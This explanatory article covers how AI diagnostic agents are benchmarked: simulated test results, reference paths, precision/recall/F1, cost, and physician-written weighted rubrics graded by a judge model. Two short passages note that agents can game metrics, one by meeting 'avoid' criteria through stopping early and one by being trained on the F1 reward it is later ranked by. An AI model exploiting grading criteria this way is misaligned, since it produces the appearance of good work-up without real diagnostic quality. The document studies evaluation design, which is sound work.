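# Evaluating AI diagnostic agents with weighted criteria written by physicians

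## What a diagnostic agent does and what there is to grade

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that works through a patient's case one step at a time and chooses each step itself. It starts with a short description of the complaint, then asks questions or orders tests and takes in the results until it commits to a diagnosis. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with instructions that limit them to a few kinds of action. Researchers test them mainly on simulated patients.

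Grading an agent is harder than grading earlier medical AI. A program that reads chest X-rays produces one output per image, which an examiner can compare with one correct answer. An agent produces a trajectory, the full ordered record of its steps and the results it received. Two agents may reach the same diagnosis, but a physician would judge their trajectories very differently if one ordered the decisive test first and the other ordered six scans while the patient was bleeding.

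One way to grade the whole trajectory is to have physicians write a rubric for each case. A rubric is a list of criteria, which are statements that a reader can judge met or not met, such as "the agent ordered a blood count before any scan." Physicians give each criterion a weight in points based on its clinical importance. A second language model, called the judge model, usually reads the trajectory and decides whether it meets each criterion.

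### One case, step by step

*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete trajectory that shows the loop at its simplest. A man has had abdominal pain for several hours. It began around the navel and moved to the lower right, and he also has chills, nausea and diarrhoea. DiagAgent, a language model the team trained for diagnosis, lists appendicitis and gastroenteritis as possibilities and orders a complete blood count to look for infection or inflammation. Neutrophils, the white cells that typically rise in bacterial infection, are at 83.6%, above the normal limit of 71%. The agent writes that this supports appendicitis and orders a CT scan, which shows an appendix swollen to 1.2 cm with fluid around it. On its third turn, the agent writes that it has enough information and diagnoses appendicitis.

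In every turn before the last, the agent gives a provisional diagnosis, proposes one further test and explains why it chose that test. The agent also decides when to stop, and systems differ widely in how long they continue. On the benchmark's hospital cases, DeepSeek-v3, a large general-purpose model, finished after about 2.5 turns on average, while the largest version of DiagAgent took 6.66. Each case has a reference path, which is the sequence of tests and the diagnosis taken from the real or published case, and it serves as the answer key. The reference paths for the hospital cases average about five tests before the diagnosis. Physicians call stopping too soon premature closure. Stopping too late wastes money and time, and some tests carry risks.

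*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its agents can question the patient, for example about recent travel, as well as order tests and give a diagnosis. The agents that Qiu and colleagues test, by contrast, receive an already compiled history and can only order a test or give a diagnosis, so the results don't measure how well an agent interviews patients.

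### Why the results come from a simulator

The evaluation needs a source of test results. A real hospital record holds results only for the tests that the patient's own doctors ordered. If the agent asks for a scan that nobody took, there is no result to return, and the trajectory cannot continue.

An evaluation can use only real results if it keeps the agent on the path the doctors took. Qiu and colleagues run one of their evaluations this way. They give the agent the real record up to some point, ask for a single next step, and then return to the real record for the next question. They draw 4,485 such questions from 750 hospital cases. In this setup, however, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices or decide when to stop.

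Nori and colleagues first tried replying "Not Available" whenever a request went beyond the published case. This leaked information, because agents could infer from a missing result that the original doctors had not taken that path, which discouraged reasonable alternative lines of enquiry. The team therefore had a language model, the Gatekeeper, invent findings consistent with the rest of the case, without marking them as synthetic. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none of the eight gave the diagnosis away.

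Qiu and colleagues went further and trained a model specifically to produce results. They call it DiagGym. It began as a small open language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the team trained it on the records of 114,239 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research archive of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. For each test in a record, the model had to predict the text of the real result from the patient's profile, the earlier results and the name of the test. In the team's notation,

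eₜ₊₁ = Φ(aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, B)

where aₜ₊₁ is the test the agent has just ordered, Eₜ is the list of earlier tests with their results, B is the patient's profile, Φ is DiagGym and eₜ₊₁ is the result it generates. The profile B includes the final diagnosis. The agent works from Eₜ and an opening account of the patient that leaves the diagnosis out.

This difference in inputs is hard to avoid, since a simulator without the diagnosis would have little basis for generating an inflamed appendix. But it may also make simulated results point to the diagnosis more plainly than real ones would. Physicians saw a similar problem when DeepSeek-v3 was used as the simulator, because it often extrapolated from the diagnosis to findings that were too severe. Three physicians reviewed a random sample of 100 cases and, by majority vote, judged 95% of DiagGym's sequences of results clinically coherent, compared with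 54% of DeepSeek-v3's.

DiagGym's results can be coherent and still differ from the patient's record. In one printed comparison, for a woman with jaundice from a blocked bile duct, DiagGym generated a bilirubin level of 6.7 mg/dL where the hospital had measured 4.3. Both are above the normal limit of 1.5 and lead to the same conclusion. DiagGym also generated a normal white cell count of 7.4 where the real one was raised, at 12.6, and left out the yellowing of her eyes. These differences don't change her diagnosis, but they could change which next step is sensible, and that is what a process grade assesses. DiagAgent was also trained in DiagGym, so in any comparison run there, only DiagAgent has practised on the simulator.

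### What DiagBench contains

Qiu and colleagues built the DiagBench benchmark around this simulator. It has a fixed set of 2,257 cases and rules for scoring any agent on them. The cases come from four sources. MIMIC-IV provides cases of emergency and intensive-care patients. PMC-OA is a collection of published case reports, and the team used only those published after January 2025 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. MTSamples consists of transcribed medical notes, many from outpatient clinics. DDXPlus consists of synthetic patients generated from statistics about diseases and symptoms.

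| Source | Cases | Cases with a rubric | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 750 | 99 | 973 |
| PMC-OA | 631 | 100 | 1,075 |
| MTSamples | 379 | 100 | 620 |
| DDXPlus | 497 | 100 | 650 |
| Total | 2,257 | 399 | 3,318 |

The mix of cases extends beyond one hospital, but the team kept only 631 of the 3,000 case reports it started with. This was partly because complicated patients with several serious illnesses were hard to fit into the format, so the remaining cases are probably simpler than the original set. DiagGym also generates results for the outpatients and synthetic patients, although it was trained on emergency and intensive-care records, which the team acknowledges may bias it.

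Each case has an opening account, a final diagnosis and a reference path. To produce the path, DeepSeek-v3 went through each record, kept the tests most informative for the final diagnosis, dropped routine ones and wrote a rationale for every step. A physician then checked each case for plausibility. In the hospital cases, the order of the tests and their results come directly from the record, but the path is still an edited route to a diagnosis known in advance rather than an exact record of what the doctors did. The DDXPlus cases had no doctors to follow. For the three sources outside MIMIC-IV, the instructions also restricted the path to laboratory, microbiology and radiology tests, which excludes electrocardiograms and endoscopies.

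Automatic metrics compare an agent's tests and diagnosis with this path. Precision, recall and F1 measure how much the agent's tests overlap with those on the path, and accuracy measures how often its diagnosis is right. These metrics use one route as the answer key. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) object to this in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* because clinical care often allows several safe routes, and they argue that a benchmark should define an acceptable range of practice. They want graders to check whether each action made sense at that point in the work-up, whether the agent skipped a safety check or took an unsafe step, and whether it wasted resources. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* also argues against single answers, but adds that an unusual route, while not automatically an error, must still rest on evidence and be safe for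 the patient in question.

Grading only the diagnosis and the list of tests therefore leaves out much of the trajectory: the order of the tests, how the agent reacted to a surprising result, its reasons, when it stopped, and what it should have raised but did not. SDBench covers part of this by adding up the dollar price of everything the agent orders. DiagBench covers more of it with 3,318 criteria, which physicians wrote after reading each case's opening account and reference path. Only 399 cases, about 18% of the benchmark, have these criteria, with a little over eight per case.

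Criteria written from the reference path can fail to match the simulated results that agents receive during testing. In one of the printed cases, a man with an infected leg, a criterion rewards the agent for ordering a wound culture "upon discovering elevated neutrophils". DiagGym returned neutrophils of 63.3%, well inside the normal range, but the agent called them elevated and ordered the culture. Because the condition in the criterion never arose, it is unclear whether a judge should count the criterion as met.

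### Where grading by criteria comes from

Medical schools have marked students against lists of this sort since the 1970s. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move between stations and carry out a set task at each, such as taking a history from an actor playing a patient. An examiner watches with a checklist, which might include whether the student felt the pulse in both wrists or sat the patient up before listening to the heart. The examiners agree on the list in advance, and every student faces the same tasks. In the older bedside examination, a student's mark depended heavily on which patient and examiner they happened to get.

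Many OSCEs also include a global rating, which is the examiner's overall judgement of the performance on a short scale. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), a study of Google's medical dialogue system AMIE, explains that checklists and global ratings are used together because a live consultation can go so many ways that no single record can serve as the correct one. A checklist makes a mark easy to explain, while a global rating can reflect problems the checklist's author did not foresee, such as a student performing every item in an order that makes no sense. DiagBench has a checklist but no global rating, so it does not mark anything its physicians did not think to write down.

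AI researchers adopted the OSCE's staging and its marking scheme somewhat separately. They tested AMIE in a fairly literal version of the exam, with 100 patient scenarios, primary care physicians as the comparison group and specialist physicians as raters. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) moved the encounter into software. In its set-up, as described in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), language models play the doctor, the patient, a moderator and a measurement service that reports test results. The doctor must state a diagnosis after at most 20 turns.

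HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applied the marking scheme on a large scale but without the encounter. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. The model being evaluated writes one reply to the last message in a conversation, and never has to order a test, wait for the result and change course. A grader model then marks each criterion as met or not met. Qiu and colleagues cite HealthBench as their inspiration and apply its method to whole trajectories, which are harder to read and judge.

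They also adopted the judge model. An OSCE needs a human examiner at each observed station, which would be very expensive at DiagBench's scale because evaluating one agent takes 3,318 verdicts and comparing a dozen takes about 40,000. DiagBench's judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It receives the trajectory and one criterion and must reply "Yes" or "No". *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* treats this kind of judging as a scalable way to assess open-ended output, provided someone checks the judge against experts.

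### An invented case

The following patient and agent are invented to keep the scoring arithmetic simple. A 28-year-old woman arrives with abdominal pain and low blood pressure. She has a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, meaning that an embryo has implanted outside the womb, the tissue around it has torn, and she is bleeding into her abdomen. She needs resuscitation (fluids and blood to keep her circulation going), and she needs a surgeon quickly.

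DiagBench contains a real patient with the same condition, though the details and criteria differ. The physicians gave 10 points, the most on their scale, to a plan that combined fluids, the surgical team and immediate transfer to the operating room. DiagAgent reached the right diagnosis but missed that criterion. Qiu and colleagues answer that they built the agent to diagnose and that emergency treatment is outside its scope. That fairly describes its training, but the physicians evidently considered emergency treatment part of the task.

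In the invented case, the reference path starts with a pregnancy test, followed by a blood count to help gauge the bleeding, blood typing so that the hospital can transfuse matching blood, and a pelvic ultrasound to look for the pregnancy and for free blood. It ends with the diagnosis, ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Like the paths in DiagBench, it lists tests and a diagnosis but no treatment.

Agent A orders a pregnancy test, a pelvic ultrasound and a CT scan, but not the blood count or blood typing. It then correctly diagnoses a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and stops without ever mentioning resuscitation or a surgeon.

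## What precision, recall and accuracy capture, and what they miss

Of DiagBench's four automatic metrics, three compare the agent's tests with the reference path. Precision is the share of the agent's tests that are on the path, and recall is the share of the path's tests that the agent ordered. F1 combines those two. The fourth metric, accuracy, depends only on the final diagnosis. If T is the set of tests the agent ordered and R is the set of tests on the path, then

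precision = |T ∩ R| / |T|

recall = |T ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where |T ∩ R| is the number of tests in both sets.

Agent A, from the invented case, ordered a pregnancy test, a pelvic ultrasound and a CT scan. The first two are on the path, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The path has four tests and the agent missed the blood count and the blood typing, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does. For example, an agent that ordered only the pregnancy test would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, while the ordinary average would be 0.63.

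Agent A named the right disease, so its diagnosis counts as correct. No agent could do better on accuracy in this case.

### A language model does the matching

Using these formulas requires a way to tell when two names refer to the same test. In DiagBench's real case of ruptured ectopic pregnancy, DiagAgent ordered "Human Chorionic Gonadotropin", the hormone that a pregnancy test detects. A program that compared names letter by letter would not match this to "pregnancy test".

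Qiu and colleagues therefore give GPT-4o both lists and ask it for two counts. For precision, it counts the agent's tests that appear on the path, and for recall, it counts the path's tests that appear among the agent's. The counts can differ, for example when an agent orders one panel that covers two entries on the path. GPT-4o also marks each diagnosis "Correct" or "Wrong". Its instructions allow for synonyms and for answers that add complications to the right disease, but they do not cover answers that offer a choice. In the printed case of the infected leg, DiagAgent's final diagnosis was "cellulitis or osteomyelitis", while the reference diagnosis was cellulitis, an infection of the skin. Osteomyelitis is an infection of the bone and usually needs much longer treatment.

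The team checked this step against physicians' judgments. For each metric, it drew 100 instances at random, and three physicians from a panel of twelve judged each one independently. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on all 100 diagnoses, while individual physicians agreed with the majority 92.67% of the time on average. On the test counts, GPT-4o differed from the physicians' median by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.15 for the physicians.

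The diagnosis result is about as good as a sample of 100 can give, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The counting error matters more than it looks because the lists are short. If GPT-4o missed one match for Agent A, the agent's precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.33. Such errors should partly cancel out over hundreds of cases, so they are a bigger problem for judging a single trajectory than for comparing systems.

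### DiagBench's automatic results

The table gives percentages for the largest version of DiagAgent and three general-purpose models. The hospital cases are from MIMIC-IV, which also supplied DiagAgent's training data. The other 1,507 cases are from the three remaining sources.

| System | Cases | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent-14B | Hospital | 42.0 | 52.1 | 43.7 | 62.7 |
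| Claude-4-Sonnet | Hospital | 37.1 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Hospital | 35.1 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Hospital | 29.0 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 38.5 |
| DiagAgent-14B | Other | 26.1 | 57.3 | 33.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Other | 37.4 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Other | 39.7 | 22.7 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Other | 34.4 | 39.0 | 33.4 | 52.8 |

The F1 scores are lower than those calculated directly from the precision and recall beside them, as happens when a team computes F1 for each case and then averages the results.

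DiagAgent beats all the outside systems on the hospital cases, with the largest gap in recall. Qiu and colleagues describe its recall as more than four times that of the strongest baselines, but in their own results it is about twice Claude's. Recall does measure a real failing here. DeepSeek-v3's trajectories contain only about one and a half tests on average, while the average path has five, so its recall could not get much above 30% even if every test it ordered were on the path.

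Accuracy also partly reflects the work-up. In the evaluation that keeps agents on the doctors' path, each model saw the whole path before giving its diagnosis. DeepSeek-v3 diagnosed 72.3% of hospital cases correctly under this condition, compared with 47.1% when it had to choose its own tests. DiagAgent's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 62.7%. DiagGym's simulated results may explain part of both drops, but a model that gathers poor evidence evidently makes more wrong diagnoses.

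DiagAgent compares less well with other systems outside the hospital cases. It still has the best accuracy and recall, but only one of the other thirteen systems has lower precision, and its F1 is level with Llama 3.3's. It orders about six tests per case, and roughly a quarter of them are on the path. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the other tests are unnecessary.

### Where the scores mislead

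Precision, recall and F1 don't depend on the order of an agent's tests, because they are calculated on sets. If Agent A had sent the woman for a CT scan first and tested for pregnancy last, all three scores would be the same. She is bleeding and has low blood pressure, so the order could determine whether she reaches surgery in time.

The three metrics also give every test the same weight. An agent that ordered the blood count, the blood typing and a CT scan would tie with Agent A on all three. Two of its three tests would be on the path, and it would have done two of the path's four tests. But it would have no test result showing that the woman was pregnant.

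Precision counts any test outside the path as an error, however sensible. Suppose Agent A had added a coagulation profile, which measures how well the blood clots. Its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, yet for DiagBench's real patient with this condition, the physicians wrote a criterion that rewards coagulation studies. A CT scan lowers precision in the same way, although the physicians wrote another criterion against letting further imaging delay surgery.

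More fundamentally, the path records what doctors did, which may not have been the best thing to do. Doctors order some tests out of habit or because a local protocol requires them, so a high F1 means only that the agent's actions resemble an edited version of the doctors' actions.

Qiu and colleagues used F1 as part of the reward when training DiagAgent, and also trained versions without it to test its effect. Adding the F1 reward raised the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 on hospital cases from 32.8% to 43.9%, but its accuracy only from 60.4% to 61.5%. For a version built on Llama, F1 rose from 34.8% to 38.6% and accuracy from 52.5% to 53.3%. The largest version's accuracy rose more, from 58.3% to 62.7%, but in all three comparisons the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap. So an agent can learn to follow the path much more closely without diagnosing much better. The F1 reward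 also means that DiagAgent was trained on the metric later used to rank it against general models, which had no such training.

Accuracy also has a weakness, because an agent can be right on very little evidence. In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) compared their company's medical system with GPT-5 running on a deliberately basic prompt, in 254 synthetic cases. GPT-5 averaged 0.66 exchanges with the simulated patient and named the right disease 86.6% of the time. The company's system averaged 11.85 exchanges and reached 91.3%. The gap was much wider for the list of alternative diagnoses, where GPT-5 scored 23.6% and the company's system 46.7%. The benchmark is the vendor's own and GPT-5's prompt was basic, so the results are weak evidence of which system is better. But they do show that agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they ask.

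### Labelling the tests that matter

Several teams have tried to fix these faults while keeping the scoring automatic. One approach is to have physicians label the tests in advance. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) does this for 211 cases of brain and spine imaging from a European teaching collection. The agent starts with the patient's history and asks for one scan at a time. If the case contains that scan, the agent receives the images and updates a list of four possible diagnoses with probabilities. At least two physicians per case labelled every scan as essential, optional or unnecessary. Three separate scores use the labels and the record of requests:

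essential-evidence recall = essential scans obtained / all essential scans

unmatched-request rate = requests for scans the case does not contain / all requests

optional burden = optional scans obtained / all scans obtained

Separate scores show different kinds of bad work-up that a single F1 score would blend. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest unmatched-request rate of the thirteen models, at 10%, and the lowest optional burden, but it obtained only 43% of the essential scans. Gemini 3 Flash obtained 77% of them, the most of any model, but 23% of its requests matched nothing.

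The team also counted how often a model had both a sufficiently correct diagnosis and every essential scan. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 30.9% of cases, while GPT-5.4 reached 15.8%. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the diagnoses, so its lead deserves some caution, but that makes it hard to explain why even the top score was so low. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini received full credit for diagnosing caudal regression syndrome, a malformation of the lower spine, without obtaining the relevant MRI scans. When the team withheld all imaging from a group of representative models, their average diagnosis score fell from 0.39 to 0.26, which is still two thirds of the original score.

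These labels leave some faults. A reasonable request for a scan still counts as unmatched if the published case does not include that scan. The formulas also do not penalize scans labelled unnecessary. Those scans enter only the denominator of the optional burden, so they lower it. The labels are also partly a matter of opinion. The team left 20 of the 211 cases out of its experiments because disagreements persisted after a senior physician's review.

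Weighting whole categories of test takes less work, since nobody has to label individual cases. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 510 published case reports, in which the model is given the diagnosis and has to recover the information that led the doctors to it. It sorts every request into one of ten categories and gives each category a weight. Pathology, such as a biopsy, is worth 2.00, imaging 1.50, a laboratory test 1.00 and a physical examination 0.50. The paper describes these weights as heuristic.

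The categories are too coarse to show that Agent A omitted blood typing. DiagTrace's main comparison keeps only the first request in each category, so Agent A's trajectory and the reference path, which has three laboratory tests and an ultrasound, both become "laboratory, imaging". Agent A would get perfect precision and recall despite the omission.

### Scoring the order

Both benchmarks also score the order of tests by comparing pairs. If the reference puts the pregnancy test before the ultrasound and the agent requested them in that order, the pair counts as correct. The score is the share of correct pairs among the tests that the agent and the reference have in common. DDx-TRACE lets physicians mark two scans as tied, so that either order is acceptable. DiagTrace compares categories and counts pairs with heavier weights more.

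An agent that requested tests in random order would get about half of its pairs right. In DDx-TRACE, the best model scored 0.619, but the average across thirteen models was 0.395, which is worse than random. The models may consistently request tests in a different order from the physicians. But the three lowest-scoring models also requested the fewest scans, so the low average may partly reflect how few they requested.

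Wang and colleagues report a second measure of order, the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of categories that appears in the same relative order in both trajectories, ignoring anything in between. The score is the weight of that series divided by the weight of the whole reference, so a model can raise it just by covering more categories. Among four models, Kimi K2.5 scored highest on this measure (0.561) and lowest on pairs (0.601), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on pairs (0.690).

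DiagTrace's reference order is unreliable. It follows the order in which a case report presents events, which is not always chronological. Two human annotators also checked two complete trajectories against the articles and found that neither had preserved the article's order during extraction. In DDx-TRACE, physicians chose the preferred order themselves, which is slower but reflects clinical judgment about what should come first.

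### A checklist that never reads the case

Wang and colleagues ran a comparison that any benchmark based on recall could use. They wrote a checklist of 14 requests, starting with history, physical examination, laboratory tests, microbiology and imaging, and made the same requests in the same order in every case, regardless of the patient, the diagnosis or the previous answers. They then measured how many of the documented findings the checklist recovered in 16 cases, stopping it after as many requests as the model it was compared with had made.

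| Model | Model's recall | Checklist's recall | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.546 | 0.524 | 0.022 (−0.055 to 0.104) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.638 | 0.540 | 0.097 (−0.019 to 0.216) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.689 | 0.531 | 0.159 (0.047 to 0.277) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.207 (0.108 to 0.327) |

The fixed checklist recovered about half of the findings. Two of the models did clearly better. For GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the interval for the difference from the checklist includes zero, so they may have done no better than the checklist, even though they had the diagnosis and the checklist didn't use it. There were only sixteen cases, and a larger sample might show a difference.

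A recall of 0.55 therefore means little without knowing what a fixed list of tests would score on the same cases. Qiu and colleagues give no such baseline for DiagBench. Its tests are more specific than DiagTrace's requests, so a fixed list should do less well, but a blood count is a common first test in emergency medicine and probably appears on many of the paths. It is unclear how much of DiagAgent's 52% recall a standard panel of emergency tests would achieve, but this would be easy to check.

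### Scoring without a reference path

Agents can also be scored on what their tests reveal. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic using about 150,000 hospital records and scores agents with fixed rules, without a judge model. One of its measures is the share of the patient's abnormal laboratory and microbiology results that the agent found. This measure does not reward an agent for repeating routine tests that came back normal.

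For diagnosis, the agent submits a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The rules compare it with the recorded code, first by broad block and then by the narrower three-character category. No model has to decide whether two names mean the same disease, but the blocks are wide. Ectopic pregnancy and miscarriage share a block, so an agent that misdiagnosed Agent A's patient as having a miscarriage would still be marked correct at the block level.

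The results again show that models can gather very different amounts of evidence and still have similar diagnostic accuracy. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, ordered almost no tests and uncovered 1.3% of the abnormal results, but it got the broad diagnostic block right in 28.2% of cases. Baichuan-M2-32B uncovered 65.6% of the abnormal results and got the block right in 29.4% of cases. The gap was larger for the narrower diagnostic category, which Lingshu got right in 11.6% of cases and Baichuan in 19.2%.

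Coverage of abnormal results doesn't penalize excessive testing, so an agent could reach 100% by ordering every test in the hospital. It also gives no credit for normal results that rule something out, even though a negative pregnancy test, for example, can be the most useful result for a woman with abdominal pain.

SDBench, the benchmark from Nori and colleagues, has no list of correct tests and discourages over-ordering by keeping a running total of costs. It reports each system's accuracy and average cost per case. A sensible test that the original doctors never ordered adds to the cost but does not count as a mistake.

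Microsoft built its own agent for this benchmark, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh each test's value against its cost. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85% of the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, with a reported accuracy of 83%. According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the physicians were right in 22% of cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of American emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft estimates that MAI-DxO's diagnoses cost a third to a half as much as those of existing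 systems.

These large margins are good evidence that AI agents can work through a difficult case step by step. The comparison with doctors is less conclusive. 박 relays TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas in a hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the evaluation did not establish what would happen to patients. A study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is meant to address that.

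Cost is also a poor measure of clinical judgement. The order of the tests doesn't change the bill, and a cheap test can matter most. Agent A would do fairly well under this kind of scoring because it has the right diagnosis and, although the CT scan adds to its bill, it saves money by skipping the blood count and blood typing. Neither its accuracy nor its cost would show that the hospital has no matched blood ready for the patient.

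## How physicians write the criteria

A physician who knows Agent A's case can write the step the agent missed into a rubric as "the agent orders blood typing." A rubric score is only as good as its criteria, so it matters who writes them, what the writers have read beforehand and whether anyone checks their work.

### DiagBench's procedure

Qiu and colleagues drew 100 cases at random from each of the benchmark's four sources. For each case, two physicians separately read the patient's opening account and the complete reference path, then wrote the criteria they thought critical for judging the work-up. The team wanted the criteria to cover the process, such as which hypotheses the agent forms and which tests it orders, as well as the final diagnosis.

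A third physician then checked that the criteria covered the whole work-up, from complaint to diagnosis, and that each one was coherent and well defined. The team dropped cases whose criteria covered too little, which removed only one of the 400. Finally, a fourth physician gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 10.

Having two physicians write the criteria guards against the blind spots of either one. Since both wrote about the same patient, their lists could also have shown how far physicians agree on what matters, but Qiu and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlapped or how they merged them. If only one physician asked for a blood count, someone had to decide whether to keep that criterion, and that decision affects the score as much as writing the criteria does.

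The rubrics are longer for more complicated patients. The published case reports average almost 11 criteria each and the hospital cases almost 10, compared with a little over 6 for the outpatient notes and the synthetic patients.

The criteria don't always fit what the agents can do. The team's design includes grading history taking, but DiagBench's agents cannot ask questions. They also cannot give fluids or call a surgeon, so every system in the comparison, including DiagAgent, can earn points for treatment only by volunteering the advice in its explanation.

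### What the criteria test

Qiu and colleagues print the criteria for two hospital patients, the man with the infected leg and the woman with the ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Most of these criteria fit one of six types.

| What it tests | Example from DiagBench | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| A required action | Order "type and screen/crossmatch" and coagulation studies | Ectopic pregnancy |
| Timing or order | "Prioritizing a Complete Blood Count (CBC) in the initial assessment" | Infected leg |
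| A dangerous disease to rule out | "ruling out vascular complications, such as deep vein thrombosis" | Infected leg |
| A response to a result | Suggest blood cultures once *Staphylococcus aureus* grows from the wound | Infected leg |
| A justified stop | Confirm the diagnosis after negative blood cultures, "avoiding unnecessary further investigations" | Infected leg |
| An action to avoid | Do not let further imaging delay surgery | Ectopic pregnancy |

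Recall measures whether the agent ordered the required tests, provided they are on the reference path. It can't show whether the agent ordered blood cultures because of the wound culture result or would have ordered them anyway. It also can't show whether the agent considered deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can make a leg red and swollen as an infection does. A physician may rule out a clot from the history and examination without ordering a test.

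Some criteria fall outside the six types. Both rubrics give 10 points for naming the right disease, which accuracy also measures, so the rubric score does not measure process alone. Other criteria grade the explanation, including one that requires the agent to say why each test is necessary and how it will change immediate decisions.

Criteria about what to avoid are easy to get wrong because an agent can meet them by doing nothing. This problem arose in *ResidencyRL* (2026), which has a separate rubric for each of 299 simulated patients. One criterion is that the AI doctor should not recommend urgent care for symptoms that are probably chronic. An agent could satisfy it by ending the conversation early, so *ResidencyRL* assigns a fixed default mark on every criterion when an encounter is cut short. DiagBench has no such rule, although some of its agents stop after two or three turns.

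*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends sorting each case's items into required, optional and prohibited. It cites a study of long documents in nine professional fields, in which models covered more than two thirds of the items on expert checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. A list of only required items would reward an agent for mentioning everything, including things that are wrong. DiagBench has a few criteria against overtesting, but most of the printed ones require something to be present.

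### What makes a criterion gradable

Graders can apply a criterion consistently if it makes one claim and the trajectory shows whether that claim is true. The physician also has to make the clinical judgement when writing the criterion, because words such as "appropriately" and "timely" leave that judgement to the grader.

In the leg case, one criterion requires the agent to consider osteomyelitis, a bone infection, "appropriately" throughout, without neglecting the more probable cellulitis. DiagAgent wrote "cellulitis or osteomyelitis" in its first turn and again in its final diagnosis, after three tests that did not help distinguish the two. It received full marks for this criterion. One physician might accept that answer as keeping an open mind, while another might call it a failure to decide.

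A criterion from the ectopic pregnancy case has the same weakness and is easier to repair. The woman arrived in an unstable condition, and a bedside ultrasound had already shown fluid in her abdomen. The criterion reads, in part, "Appropriately manage imaging", and asks the agent to recognise that further scans should not delay surgery. DiagAgent ordered a pelvic ultrasound and two more blood tests, never mentioned surgery, and received all 8 points. It is hard to say whether that was wrong. Nothing in a trajectory shows what an agent recognises, and a scan cannot delay an operation that nobody has proposed. A gradable version would be:

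*The agent recommends urgent surgical review before it orders any scan.*

DiagAgent clearly fails this version. The rewrite also forces the author to take a position. Some physicians would accept a quick ultrasound while the surgeon is on the way, and they could write "no later than the turn in which it orders its first scan" instead. With either wording, the grader doesn't have to guess which the author meant.

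*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), which evaluates AI doctors in live remote consultations, sets three requirements for each criterion. A rater must be able to verify it from the recording alone, leaving it out must plausibly change the assessment, urgency or treatment, and its wording must allow for different acceptable clinical styles. The research team then reviewed scoring errors to find criteria that were ambiguous, redundant or insensitive to clinically important differences.

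Overlapping criteria can penalize the same mistake twice because their points are added together. If Agent A's rubric included both "the agent orders no CT scan" and "the agent orders no further test once the ultrasound shows the ectopic pregnancy," Agent A would lose points twice for its one unnecessary scan. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) therefore requires criteria that do not overlap and that each make a single assertion. Each criterion also comes with a written justification and, where appropriate, a guideline. A second clinician reviews the rubric for missing criteria and for claims that would be hard to defend, and the written justifications make this review easier.

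That study's task filter has a weakness, though. It keeps a task only if three leading models score below 0.60 on average, and on one of the study's five tasks they averaged 0.09. A low score may mean the case is hard, but it may also mean the criteria are unreasonable or that no grader can tell when an answer meets them. The filter keeps both kinds of task, so the clinician has to catch the ones with bad criteria during review.

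Splitting a criterion also affects partial credit. DiagBench's 10-point emergency criterion has three parts, so under yes-or-no marking, an agent that starts fluids and calls the surgeon but forgets the transfer to the operating room should get nothing. The team that evaluates live consultations avoids this by marking each item 0, 1 or 2, with a description of what counts as absent, partial or adequate. Jiang and colleagues favour yes-or-no items for automated grading, citing a general study in which replacing subjective rating scales with yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. They caution that this is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. That evidence favours splitting the emergency criterion into three yes-or-no criteria.

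### How other benchmarks write their criteria

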